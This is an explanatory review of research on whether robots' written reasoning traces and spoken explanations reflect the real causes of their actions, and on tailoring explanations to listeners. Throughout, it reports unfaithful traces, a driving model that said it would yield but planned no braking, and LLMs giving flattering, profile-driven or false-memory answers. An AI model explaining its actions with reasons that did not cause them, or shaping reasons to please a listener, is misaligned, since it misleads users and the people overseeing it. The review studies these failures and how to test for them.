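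For models with fewer inputs, software can automate this. HEXAR includes a program trained on examples to recommend pizzas, and a tool called LIME ranks the ingredients by how much they mattered to a recommendation. LIME estimates this ranking by varying the inputs and measuring how the output changes, so it doesn't need access to the program's rules.

A VLA's inputs are harder to change because they are mostly images. In the earlier example of the robot that passed a visitor on the left, engineers could edit her out of the camera images and run the VLA again. If it then steered straight ahead, her presence had influenced the movement, which would fit the explanation that the robot was giving her room. If it still steered left, that explanation would look doubtful.

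This test has its own weaknesses. An edited image may contain smudges or odd shadows that affect the VLA, so engineers would need to try several edits, including some that left the visitor in place. The robot's first movement also changes what its camera sees next, so they would need a simulator to follow the new path for more than a moment. Even a clear result would show only that the visitor affected the robot's path. The VLA might have steered left to give her room, or because people in its training recordings usually passed on that side.

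## Whether the reasons a model states are the reasons it acted

Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) now write a few sentences of reasoning before they move. A robot can log these sentences and repeat them to anyone who asks why it acted, whereas a VLA without them has no explanation to offer. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves the robot's performance and faithful if it reflects how the robot chose its action. They point out that reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

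Suppose the hospital replaces its guide robot's route planner with a VLA, and the robot again leads a visitor up the ramp. When she asks why, it says, "The lift was full, so I took the ramp." She can't tell where that sentence came from. The VLA may have written it in a reasoning trace before the robot moved, or afterwards in reply to her question. A separate model may instead have written it from the camera images, describing what the robot seemed to be doing.

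Only the reasoning trace existed early enough to influence the movement. A reason written afterwards can't have caused the movement, so it is faithful only if the model correctly identifies the cause, for instance from the log. A separate model that sees only the images has to infer the cause.

### A second model describing the view

Sotomi, Kodi and Arab (2025), in *Trust Through Transparency*, built a small wheeled robot that explains its navigation aloud. One model captions a camera image, and other software produces a heatmap meant to show which parts of the image mattered most to the caption. GPT-3.5 Turbo then combines the caption and a summary of the heatmap into one sentence. The researchers prompted it to begin with "I see" and end with "a random suitable rerouting phrase of your choice".

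The sentence could truthfully mention people ahead, because the caption described them. But the prompt contained nothing from the software that planned the route, so GPT-3.5 had to make up the part about rerouting, as instructed. In one of the two tests, the robot was driven manually, so any change of route would have been the driver's decision. The heatmap doesn't explain the route either, because it concerns only the caption.

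In a study by Sotomi and colleagues, 73.3% of the 30 students and staff who watched the robot agreed that its explanations helped them understand its decisions, and 66.7% said they trusted it more. The study also reports that the system's output was correct for 82% of 196 images, which the researchers treat as a measure of agreement with human expectations. None of these figures measures whether an explanation matched the planner's actual reason. The explanations also took about 20 seconds on average to appear, and a robot may have moved on to another decision by then.

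### How a movement can bypass the trace

A trace written before the action has a better chance of being faithful, but the timing doesn't guarantee it. Foutter and colleagues express what such a model does as an equation:

π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) × π(z | o)

- o is the observation, meaning the camera images and other sensor data.
- z is the reasoning trace.
- a is the action. For a car, this is a series of positions to drive through.
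- π is the policy, the model that turns observations into actions. Here it gives the probability of each possible output.
- The vertical bar means "given".

The chance that the model writes a certain trace and makes a certain movement is the chance that it writes the trace given what it sees, times the chance that it makes the movement given both the trace and what it sees.

This is a basic rule of probability, so it holds whether or not the trace influences the movement. The o in π(a | z, o) means that the model still has the images when it chooses how to move, so the movement need not depend on the trace. If the model uses the images alone, π(a | z, o) equals π(a | o), and the trace makes no difference.

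Imagine two guide robots facing a lift with three people inside. Each writes "lift full" 90% of the time and mistakenly writes "lift free" the other 10%.

| | Takes the ramp after writing "lift full" | Takes the ramp after writing "lift free" |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that uses its trace | 95% | 10% |
| Robot that bypasses its trace | 95% | 95% |

Each robot writes "lift full" and then takes the ramp in 85.5% of cases (0.90 × 0.95). A visitor would nearly always get the same sensible reason from either robot, but it would be the real reason for only one of them. When the trace is wrong, the robot that uses its trace usually heads for the crowded lift, while the other still takes the ramp.

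Foutter and colleagues describe what a fully faithful model would do instead. They split the trace into a description of the scene (z₁), a justification for the move (z₂) and a decision (z₃), and make each part depend only on the one before it:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

The images now affect only the scene description, so they can influence the movement only through the words. Few robots could work like this, because an instruction such as "grasp the cup" does not give the cup's position to the millimetre, and a robot arm needs the images for that. A more realistic aim is for the trace to determine the choices people ask about, such as whether to take the ramp or the lift, and for the images to guide the details of the movement.

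### Changing a step of the trace

Engineers can test whether a model's reasoning trace affects its actions by changing one step of the trace and seeing whether the action changes to match. Foutter and colleagues write this change as do(zₖ = zₖ′), where "do" means that someone inserts the new step instead of letting the model write it. If a car's trace contains the decision to keep its lane and engineers replace it with "turn right", a faithful model should turn right.

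Suppose the guide robot wrote, "Lift full. Take the ramp." The test would have four steps:

1. Keep the camera images exactly as they were.
2. Replace "lift full" with "lift free".
3. Delete the rest of the trace and let the model write it again. Otherwise the robot might simply follow "take the ramp".
4. Run the model many times in a simulator and count how often the robot heads for the lift.

If the robot usually heads for the lift, the sentence about the lift influenced its choice. If it keeps taking the ramp, the sentence probably had little effect, although the model might instead have compared "lift free" with the images, found the lift crowded and rightly stayed out. Engineers could reduce this ambiguity by repeating the test with images in which the people inside are hard to see, so that the model has less to check the sentence against. They should also try replacing the trace with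 gibberish and removing it entirely, to find out whether any disturbance to the text would have changed the movement.

Such tests began with models that only produce text. As Foutter and colleagues recount, Turpin, Lanham and others showed in 2023 that a plausible reasoning trace need not reflect how a model reached its answer. They altered what the model read or wrote, or made it answer before it had finished reasoning. Researchers later found unfaithful traces in more natural use, and questioned whether many existing measures can identify causes.

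*Fast ECoT* (2025) adapts the early-answer test to robots. The researchers make the model choose an action after only the first few steps of its trace, then score how far that action is from the one it chooses after the full trace. A high score means that the later steps mattered. When the model had written no reasoning, the score was notably low, which suggests that its action was already close to the final one. According to the paper, this is probably because the researchers had started from a model that acted without reasoning. The score measures only how much the action changes, so it can't show whether the change matches the stated reasoning.

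### Tests on a robot arm and a car

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm and writes a new reasoning trace before every 10 steps of movement. The arm worked on ten simulated tabletop tasks, such as turning on a stove. The researchers swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the trace or both, so that "stove" might become "cream cheese box". They ran each combination 600 times.

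| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Correct trace inserted | 59.3% |

Inserting a correct trace raised success by 47.8 percentage points, with an improvement in all ten tasks, so the arm's movements depended at least partly on the trace. But the trace did not fully determine them. Trinh and colleagues had predicted success within 5 to 15 points of the 97.3% rate, and it fell 38 points short. They also did not test the wrong instruction with an empty trace, so some of the improvement may have come from removing a wrong trace rather than adding a correct one.

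*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model and found that its reasoning traces had much less influence. In 100 simulated attempts, the arm succeeded 86% of the time with its own traces, 89% with corrected ones, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no trace. None of these differences was statistically significant. Replacing the trace changed between 19% and 27% of the commands to the gripper, but not in the direction the new words described.

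The researchers also compared the model's own traces with what the gripper did next. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way 9.0% of the time and the opposite way 14.9% of the time. In the other 76.1%, it moved by no more than 2 mm. Many of those cases may be harmless, because the model could write "grasp the bowl" well before the arm reaches it. But this delay doesn't explain the opposite movements well. When the model wrote that it would release an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

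The two studies can both be right because they put the model in different situations. Karnik and colleagues gave it correct instructions, so it could choose its movements from the instruction and the images. In the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, the inserted trace was the only text that named the right object, and all ten tasks took place in the same scene, so the model couldn't infer the goal from the images. In three other sets of tasks, where the model could infer more of the goal from the scene or the type of task, swapping the names in the trace lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points. This fits an argument from research on text-only models, summarised by Trinh and colleagues, that a trace is more informative when the model can't do the task without writing it.

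A public robot's trace may therefore be least reliable as an explanation of its actions when the situation is obvious. If the camera shows a lift packed with people, a VLA may avoid it without relying on the words "lift full" in its trace. Even if an engineer found that the trace determined the robot's route in a confusing corridor, they could not assume that it also did so at the lift.

Karnik and colleagues found a closer link between stated reasons and actions in Alpamayo 1.5, a VLA from Nvidia that drives cars. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight ahead was green. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with a sentence about the yellow arrow, the planned movement changed and the car slowed towards a stop.

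They then used a second model to correct Alpamayo's traces as it wrote them. When the second model predicted that a trace would be wrong, it raised the probability of words that would lead to a correct one. The share of correct traces rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic. On a smaller sample, a different AI judge found a rise from 67.8% to 79.5%.

In 300 simulated drives where the uncorrected model had strayed far from the human driver's path, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 drives, the fall was small and not statistically significant. Alpamayo also wrote more than twice as many statements about braking, and slowed down more after them. The same kind of correction greatly improved what DeepThinkVLA wrote about grasping, but its success rate at the task barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%.

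Gibberish changed 22% of DeepThinkVLA's gripper commands although it contained no reasons, so a trace can influence an action without explaining it. A trace explains an action only if changing its meaning makes the robot act as the new words describe.

### Five consistency checks

Foutter and colleagues wanted to train models to write more faithful traces. They considered intervention tests generally impractical as a training target, so they looked instead at whether the images, the parts of the trace and the movement were consistent with one another.

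The researchers began by comparing two versions of Alpamayo on 200 driving scenes. One had learned from annotated examples of human driving, and the other had been trained further with rewards for goals such as staying close to a human driver's path. An annotator compared the two traces for each scene and judged whether each fitted the image, and the researchers measured which version planned the more accurate path.

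The further-trained version's steering improved most reliably when its trace was also better. But its path often improved when the trace was the same or worse, so a model can learn to drive better without learning to explain better. The researchers call the link between trace quality and driving quality inconclusive, and with 200 scenes divided into six categories, their comparison could easily have missed a moderate link. This result doesn't conflict with the finding that Alpamayo responds to corrected traces, because the researchers compared traces without changing them.

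They then trained a planner of their own to write a scene description, a justification and a decision before planning a path. An AI judge applied five checks to the results. The percentages below come from about 20,000 driving scenes in Germany, but the examples apply the checks to the guide robot.

| Check | How the guide robot could fail it | After learning from examples | After trajectory training | After trajectory training with a critic |
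|---|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the images | It writes "three people in the lift" when the lift is empty | 48.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| The justification follows from the description | It describes a crowd, then writes that the lift is broken | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| The decision follows from the justification | It writes that the lift is full, then decides to enter it | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
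| The movement carries out the decision | It decides on the ramp, then rolls into the lift | 60.1% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| The movement fits the justification | It writes that it will go slowly for the visitor, then races up the ramp | 43.2% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| All five | | 27.7% | 43.4% | 61.4% |

A trace counts as fully consistent only if it passes every check. The fifth check catches cases that the fourth would miss, such as a robot that carries out its decision to take the ramp but races up it. Even before the extra training, the planner nearly always wrote a decision that fitted its justification. It had much more trouble matching its words to the images or the movement, and a visitor who only hears the explanation can't judge whether they match.

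Trajectory training rewarded the planner only for planning paths close to the human driver's, yet it raised the share of fully consistent traces from 27.7% to 43.4%. The researchers then added Pinocchio, a smaller model that had learned to recognise inconsistencies and rewarded the planner for avoiding them. This raised the share to 61.4% but made the planned paths about 4% less accurate. Another method, which rewarded the planner when its traces matched the reasons given for expert driving, reached 57.5%. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on Pinocchio.

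These percentages rely heavily on one AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its judgements on 100 traces matched the majority view of four people 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. But Gemini provided both the labels that trained Pinocchio and the final scores, so the planner may partly have learned to produce what Gemini accepts, including any mistakes Gemini tends to make.

The tests also used recorded drives, so the planner proposed a path for each scene but did not drive it. The results therefore don't show what would happen once its movements changed what the cameras saw. Nobody tested the planner on a robot that guides people through a hospital.

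### Roads with invented hazards

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether the trace and the movement would change together when a hazard appeared. They used AI to add hazards to 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a falling cyclist. They then used Gemini to assess whether the reasoning and the planned path each responded to the hazard, and whether the reasoning correctly explained the change in the path.

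| Model | Reasoning responded | Movement responded | Both responded, and the reasoning accounted for the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Planner with trajectory training only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The researchers describe the planner trained with Pinocchio as 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo. That is about 5 of the 66 scenes against 3, a difference that could easily be chance. The Pinocchio-trained planner's path responded appropriately in about 21 scenes, but in about 16 of those the trace did not properly account for the car's planned movement. If the reasoning and the movement had been unrelated, both would still have responded in about 4 scenes.

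The models had not seen AI-generated images in training, and the researchers treat the results only as a rough indication of how well the models reason in unfamiliar conditions. Some failures would still matter to a bystander. In a scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, but it planned a path in which the car steered without slowing down. A cyclist who heard that explanation might reasonably expect the car to brake.

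### Why a consistent trace can still be unfaithful

Foutter and colleagues show that a trace must be consistent to meet their strict definition of faithfulness. If each part of the trace determines the next, and the last part determines the robot's movement, then the parts and the movement should all be consistent with one another. A trace that fails a consistency check therefore can't meet the definition, provided the judge is right.

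A trace can pass all five checks even if it played no part in the robot's choice. Suppose the guide robot's VLA has learned to turn towards the ramp whenever it sees many people near a doorway, whether or not they are in the lift. It has separately learned to describe lifts well. When three people are inside, it writes, "Three people in the lift. Lift full. Take the ramp," and takes the ramp. Two tests would expose the problem if the robot still took the ramp: replacing "lift full" with "lift free" in the trace, and showing the robot an empty lift with a crowd standing beside it.

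Training a planner to produce written reasoning and movements that agree doesn't ensure that the reasoning causes the movements. The planner may learn to act on what it wrote, or to write whatever fits the movement it was going to make anyway. Consistency scores would improve either way, so they can't show which the planner learned.

The researchers also tried a reward based on swapping in different traces, which is closer to an intervention test. The resulting planner's traces were fully consistent in 43.9% of the German scenes, hardly more than with trajectory training alone. The reward may have made the planner's movements depend more on its traces, but a consistency score can't measure that. Testing whether either planner was faithful would still require changing its traces and observing the planned path.

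### Checking a movement against the plan

Software can also compare a movement with the plan before the robot makes it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, developed such a method because they found that a robot arm's written plans were usually right and its movements often were not. For example, the model would write that it needed to pick up the soup and then grasp the cream cheese. Their method has three stages:

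1. The model writes the next step of its plan and proposes up to 10 different movements to carry it out.
2. A simulator predicts how each movement would end.
3. GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, compares the predicted final image with the plan. The robot carries out the first movement that passes.

In simulation, the arm completed 94% to 97% of familiar long tasks. It did up to 15% better than earlier methods on unfamiliar combinations of skills it had learned separately. When the researchers changed the background and camera angle, it completed only 45% of the tasks, though this was still more than the alternatives completed.

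The check shows whether the predicted outcome matches the plan, but not whether the plan caused the model to propose that movement. If the guide robot had written "take the ramp", GPT-4o would approve any movement that ended on the ramp, including one that the VLA had generated from the images alone.

However, selecting movements this way does give the plan some influence over what the robot does. If engineers changed the plan to "enter the lift", GPT-4o would reject movements that ended on the ramp. So the robot could truthfully say that it took the ramp because that was its plan. This answer would be more useful to someone asking what the robot will do next than to the visitor, who wants to know why the plan did not include the lift. The check would not catch a wrong reason for the plan, such as her comfort, as long as the robot ended up in the right place.

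The method also depends on accurate predictions. Wu and colleagues could copy their simulated world exactly, but a robot in a hospital would need a learned model or a digital copy of the building, including the people walking through it. They found that GPT-4o can misjudge fine contact between a gripper and an object, or scenes where something blocks the view.

### Reasons for joining a conversation

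People may also ask a robot why it spoke or stayed silent. *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human–Robot Interaction* (Spitale, Nigro and Cross, 2026) describes a study in which a single LLM controlled two robots, a Furhat and a Nao, in discussions with 66 students in 24 groups. Each group had to agree on how to divide the rooms and costs of a shared flat. At each turn, the LLM decided whether a robot should speak, which one, what it should say and to whom. It also wrote a short explanation of its decision.

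The researchers sorted 610 of these explanations into five themes:

- managing agreement, such as proposing a final solution (202)
- balancing participation, often by waiting for someone to finish a thought (167)
- highlighting the goals of the negotiation, such as a fair price (152)
- keeping the interaction going, for example by summarising (59)
- understanding the state of the conversation (30)

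In some groups, both robots' role was to move the discussion towards agreement. In others, one had that role and the other challenged people's proposals. The types of explanation did not differ significantly between these arrangements. When the roles differed, the LLM usually chose the challenger to highlight the goals of the negotiation (58 times, against 29 for the other robot) and the other robot to manage agreement (85 times, against 9 for the challenger).

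The explanations therefore tended to fit the choice of robot. This is a form of consistency, so it has the same weakness as the five checks for driving. The LLM could have picked the challenger to raise the issue of fairness, or picked it for some other reason and then written an explanation that suited that robot's role. An LLM writes its output from beginning to end, so if it wrote the decision first, the explanation could not have influenced the decision.

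Spitale and colleagues avoid calling the explanations "reasoning" because they do not claim access to how the model decided. Their study shows what reasons an LLM gives in such a conversation and how often, which could help designers notice, for instance, that the model tends to push groups towards agreement. It can't show that the stated reasons caused the robot's actions, for example that it stayed silent because someone was still thinking.

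Their records would be a good starting point for testing faithfulness, because the system stored the conversation along with each decision. Researchers could take a turn where the LLM wrote that it was waiting for someone to finish, change the transcript so that the person clearly had finished, and run the LLM again several times. If it still stayed silent, its explanation would look doubtful.

If a robot stores an explanation when it acts, it can also repeat that explanation when a student later asks why it interrupted, instead of inventing a new one that might contradict it. But the robot should present it as the reason the model gave, because even an accurately repeated explanation may not be what caused the interruption.

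### Reasoning without words

Some VLAs may stop writing traces that people can read. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) argues that language is a poor fit for controlling movement. One sentence may cover many movements, so it is only weakly connected to the movement the robot needs now. Words are also bad at describing precise positions and motion. Their model therefore reasons in lists of numbers, which it uses to choose its movements but never turns into text. On two real robots, it completed more parts of its tasks than a leading VLA did.

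This reasoning is called verifiable in the sense that a second copy of the model can use the numbers to predict the right movements, but a person can't read them. If the guide robot used such a model, engineers could store the numbers in its log, but the log would contain no phrase like "lift full" for them to change to "lift free". To find out whether the crowd had affected the robot's decision, they would have to edit the camera images instead.

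## Fitting the answer to the person and the moment

Even when a robot has the true reason for its action, it must decide how much of that reason to give, to whom and when. A first-time visitor may need to hear about the hospital robot's limit of two people in a lift, while a nurse who has heard it twenty times may want only "Lift full again." Software can adapt the answer by keeping a profile (a stored record about a particular person) or by guessing what kind of person is asking.

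### Leaving out what the listener already knows

*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) describes software that keeps a list of what the robot has already explained to each user. After every explanation, an LLM picks out what the user should have learned, such as "The robot can be obstructed by obstacles", and the software stores it with the date. When the user asks another question, the software uses cosine similarity to find related points and ignores any that score below a threshold.

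People forget, so the software also estimates the chance that the user still remembers each point:

P = e^(−λt)

Here t is the time since the robot last explained the point, and λ sets how quickly the person forgets. If λ were 0.02 per day, the chance would be 87% after a week and 55% after 30 days. The software puts these estimates into words for the LLM and chooses one of four instructions about length, from a complete explanation to a one-sentence summary.

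The researchers compared three designs, which differ in what the software uses to search the list:

- **The user's question.** One LLM writes the answer from the relevant log entries and the points the search has found.
- **The log entries.** One LLM again writes the answer, but the software searches the list with the entries that explain the event.
- **A finished explanation.** A first LLM writes a full explanation without any information about the user. The software searches the list with it, and a second LLM shortens it, under instructions to keep the core idea. If the search finds nothing, the user hears the full version.

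A robot may not be able to tell from a question what the person already knows. If a user asks "Why didn't you pick the apple?", the reason may be that the apple was out of reach or that the robot never saw it, and the user may know about only one of those problems.

The tests simulated conversations with a robot that patrols a rehabilitation unit and a robot that hands over objects in a kitchen. An imaginary user asked about two topics, then returned a week or a month later to ask about one of them or something new. Ideally, the software would shorten only the answers about familiar topics. The table shows how much the software shortened its answers at a medium threshold.

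| Software searches the list with | Familiar topic, after a week | Familiar topic, after a month | New topic, after a week | New topic, after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 35% | 29% | 32% | 25% |
| The log entries | 46% | 40% | 26% | 21% |
| A finished explanation | 39% | 26% | 3% | 4% |

With the first design, a nurse who had asked only about closed doors could get a shortened answer about an overheated motor. The two-stage design rarely made this mistake. It missed about half of the related points, but that only makes the answer longer than necessary.

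These averages combine the two robots, so they don't show whether the design worked better in the hospital or the kitchen. The researchers read a tenth of the explanations and found them truthful, which they expected because they had given the LLM the correct causes. No real users took part. The list records what the robot said, which may differ from what the listener understood. If a nurse's phone rang halfway through an explanation, the software would still treat her as knowing all of it.

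### Guessing who is asking

Galeas, Bensch and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior*, adapt answers to the asker's social role, which requires no history with that person. Their system is for a retirement home and uses a causal log. Each row contains an event, the conditions in the robot's program that led to it, and links to the earlier rows where those conditions arose. The system answers a question in four steps:

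1. Software trained on example questions identifies the event and guesses whether the asker is a resident, a family member or a technician.
2. It finds the most recent matching event in the log, along with its direct causes.
3. It looks up handwritten descriptions of the event and causes and joins them into a sentence with "because".
4. A small LLM rewords the sentence to suit the role and the question.

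To test the second half of the first step, 30 people each made up three questions, one in each role. The software identified the role correctly for 76 of the 90 questions (84%), although the paper's conclusion gives the figure as 79%. In most of its mistakes, it confused residents with technicians.

The same 30 people, mostly staff from a university electronics department, compared four versions of the answers to 12 questions. The version that used both the role and the question got the most votes every time and 72% overall. When the LLM received the role but not the question, it sometimes addressed the wrong person, as when a relative asked about Alberto's menu and got a reply that began "Good morning, Alberto!"

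However, some of the popular answers changed the facts. All 30 people preferred an answer that told the relative Alberto had not eaten yet, when the log recorded only that he had not ordered. Another question was why the robot was moving around a resident's room, when according to the log it was going to random places in search of something to do. Twenty-six people chose an answer in which it might remind him about his medication or help him find something, and four chose answers closer to the log. But when the asker was a resident, the more accurate answer won by 16 votes to 14.

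### Words that people can act on

A social role is only a rough guide to what someone knows. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, using robots' requests for help after a failure. In their browser game, people had to act on a written request by driving a robot, connecting two parts, fetching an object, or finding a room and making a repair there. The game showed "experts" additional information, such as part labels or room names, and hid it from "novices", so the two terms describe what people could see on the screen, not how much experience they had.

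Three recent LLMs wrote one request for each of eight scenes, and 70 people tried to follow the requests. Experts succeeded in 73.9% of attempts and novices in 57.5%. The gap ranged from 11.4 percentage points for driving the robot to 21.4 for fetching an object.

The gap was similar for requests written by people (76.9% against 60.1%). Novices did better with the LLMs' requests in all four tasks, but the researchers collected the two sets of results separately, so something other than the writing may explain the difference.

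In the task of connecting parts, novices' success varied greatly with how people had worded the request:

| Request used | Experts succeeded | Novices succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Part names only | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and visible features, such as colour | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Visible features only | 85.7% | 68.8% |

The names, such as "Vornak", were invented, so novices could not work out what they meant. Ekpo and colleagues suggest that a request should prioritize information the listener cannot discover while doing the task. They did not assign the wordings at random, so some of the difference may be due to clearer writers. Still, the result supports naming causes that people can see, such as the passengers in the lift.

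The gap between experts and novices can also shrink partly because requests work less well for experts. One program for choosing among the human-written requests picked a set that worked for 87.5% of experts and 25% of novices. Another picked a set that worked for 62.5% of both. These figures are rough because each set had only eight requests.

The researchers did not tell the LLMs which kind of listener would read a request, and listeners could not ask questions. A robot that knew what kind of listener it had, or could answer a question about the Vornak, might do better.

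### Telling people in advance

A robot can also prevent some confusion by saying what it can do before anyone asks. Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, tested this with a humanoid waiter in a kitchen laboratory. They recruited 120 people and analysed the results for 113. Each person had three conversations with one version of the robot:

- The basic version apologised when it detected a problem and carried on.
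- The reactive version also said what it had understood and what it had expected to hear.
- The proactive version began by saying that it would seat the guest and take the order, that it might mishear, and that the guest should then repeat the information.

After the first conversation, people rated the proactive robot higher than the basic one for enjoyment (3.93 against 3.34 out of 5) and willingness to use it again (4.00 against 3.48). The F statistic printed for willingness to use it again (1.48) looks too small to be significant, although the averages and their spread suggest a real difference. Ratings of trust and ease of use did not differ significantly.

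People also spoke to the proactive robot in longer sentences, averaging 4.6 words in the first conversation against 3.9 with the basic robot. They said more about what they needed, while people using the basic robot more often just named a dish. In the lowest-rated conversations, those who had heard the introduction repeated themselves when the robot didn't hear them, often with visible frustration, while people using the basic robot tended to wait, unsure what had gone wrong.

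The reactive version did not score significantly higher than the basic one. It could explain only the problems it detected, so it said nothing when its microphone missed someone's speech completely. It also raised problems that didn't matter. After one guest told it to be quick, it asked what "find 500" meant, a phrase its speech recognition had added. In a small sample of recordings, this version had more misunderstandings than the others, which may also have lowered its ratings.

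An introduction like this would suit a public robot because it requires no knowledge of the listener. It would have to be much shorter for someone walking past, and should mention only abilities the robot has.

### Strangers, groups and children

Profiles work best when the same people return under their own names. For an earlier version of the two-stage system, Gebellí, Hriscu and colleagues used two months of logs from a hospital where each nurse had an account (*Personalised Explainable Robots Using LLMs*). A museum robot usually knows nothing about the person in front of it. If it used the two-stage system, it would give strangers the full explanation, which averaged 509 characters in the tests. That is about 85 words, or 34 seconds of speech at 150 words a minute. It would be better to give strangers the short version first and offer the rest.

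*Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability* (Doğan, Markelius and Gunes, 2026) suggests adapting explanations to broad groups when individual profiles are unrealistic, as with a school robot that moves between classrooms. Children might get short, concrete explanations with pictures, while someone who can't see the pictures would need speech. But the robot can misjudge the person. If it mistook an autistic person's usual way of looking at others for discomfort, it might say, "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable." This explanation could accurately describe the robot's decision but still be wrong about the person, who may not realise the robot misread them.

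Differences in language and culture also make explanations harder to fit to the person. Reimann and colleagues recruited only fluent English speakers without severe hearing or speech impairments, so their results may not apply to many museum visitors. Galeas and colleagues note that a tone that is respectful in one culture may seem too formal in another. Their software also infers roles from wording, so it would probably need new examples for each language. A picture of a full lift could help both a child and a tourist, but Doğan and colleagues warn that gestures can be ambiguous or inappropriate in some cultures. The answer should give the same cause whatever form it takes.

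In a group, the robot also has to work out who is speaking. *HARMONI* (2026), a system for personalised conversations with several people, identified the speaker about 90% of the time and retrieved the right profile about 98% of the time. A robot that attributes one remark in ten to the wrong person might leave out something the real speaker had never heard. If Bob stays while the robot explains something to Alice, both have heard it, and Gebellí and colleagues want a future version to update both people's records. In a changing crowd of strangers, it may be simpler to answer as if everyone had just arrived.

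### Private facts in a true answer

A truthful explanation can reveal something about another person. When someone asked the retirement-home system why it had given "my father Alberto" cognitive therapy, it replied that he had a session scheduled that day. Anyone could say "my father", so guessing a speaker's social role does not establish that they are a relative. Galeas and colleagues suggest electronic badges as an additional safeguard. They also say that a robot should not speak about residents' cognitive or physical condition, because others in a common room might hear.

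In the theory of contextual integrity, which *Got a Secret?* (2026) applies to LLMs, privacy means that information flows in a way that suits the setting and the recipient. A nurse may need to know about Alberto's session, but his neighbour at lunch does not. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that knowing the user does not by itself make someone an appropriate recipient. In one of those studies, people considered it more appropriate for a robot to share information with a human coach if the user had approved it first.

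Children need particular care. In *Is it always watching?* (2025), US participants wanted complete control over the data a home robot collected from children, and preferred that it ask permission each time it used that data. A public robot that met hundreds of children a day could hardly ask permission each time, which is a good reason not to keep profiles of them.

Even a reference to an earlier conversation can reveal too much. The two-stage system tells its LLM that, if several weeks have passed since an explanation, it should mention when the robot gave it. "As I told you in March, when you asked about the fall in room 102" would tell everyone nearby what the nurse had asked and that the patient had fallen. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), people revealed less about themselves to a robot that shared more, including details of its supposed past conversations with others. One participant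 feared that the robot would tell another worker what they had said, and the researchers consider this fear one possible reason people revealed less.

*Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* (2026) proposes filtering what a shared household robot does according to who is present and what they may access. For explanations, the filter should remove restricted records before the LLM receives them, because the LLM might reveal a record even if instructed to keep it secret. If those records contain the reason for the robot's action, the robot should say, "The reason involves someone else's private information," because the LLM may otherwise give a more convenient reason.

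### Answers that please the listener

The case for personalisation is that a true answer can still fail the listener, as with the novices who didn't know what a Vornak was. The main objection is that an LLM may use what it knows about someone to please them. Suppose the guide robot's profile of a visitor records that she dislikes crowds. If the robot told her, "I took the ramp because I know you dislike crowded lifts", it would sound thoughtful, and she would have good reason to believe it. But the explanation would be false, because the robot was applying its limit of two people and would have done the same for someone who loved crowds.

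Studies of text-only LLMs suggest that this risk is real. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that placing a user's profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The details of the profile may matter less than its presence. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), 57.8% of the cases of excessive agreement involved questions on which at least three-quarters of the profiles had the same effect. *OP-Bench* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model confirms a memory it does not have. A visitor might say, "You told me yesterday that this lift was for staff," and the robot might agree although its log contains no such conversation.

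Defenders of personalisation can reply that models need not behave this way. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that profiles did not increase agreement in every model, and argues that a model can adapt to people without mirroring their views. The two-stage design offers some protection because the first LLM writes the explanation without any information about the user. The second LLM might still drop the true cause when it shortens the explanation, or add a flattering one. Software could check whether the true cause is missing or a new one has been added, and if so, have the robot give the original explanation.

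Doğan and colleagues add that a carefully tailored explanation can make a robot seem more capable than it is. They recommend limiting explanations to what the system can reliably justify and making its uncertainty clear. Under that rule, the robot could use a person's profile to choose an explanation's words, length and examples, but it could cite the person's preferences as a reason only if they had affected its decision.

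### When to speak, and for how long

It may be best for a robot to explain an action before anyone asks. People tend to want reasons when a robot surprises them, so Wang and colleagues developed an algorithm to identify surprising actions. The guide robot could say "The lift is too full, so we'll take the ramp" as it turned away from the lift. Visitors would probably stop listening if it also explained every corner it turned. Doğan and colleagues note that explanations add little when a task is simple, and can distract or overload people, so they want robots to be able to give minimal explanations or wait until someone asks.

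Once someone asks, the robot needs to answer quickly. The three designs took 3.88 seconds on average to produce an explanation, and the earlier version took 4 to 5. Twelve people in the restaurant study complained of slow responses, and some could not tell whether the robot was preparing a reply or had not heard them. A robot could immediately say "Let me check", or use a prepared sentence for common events such as a full lift.

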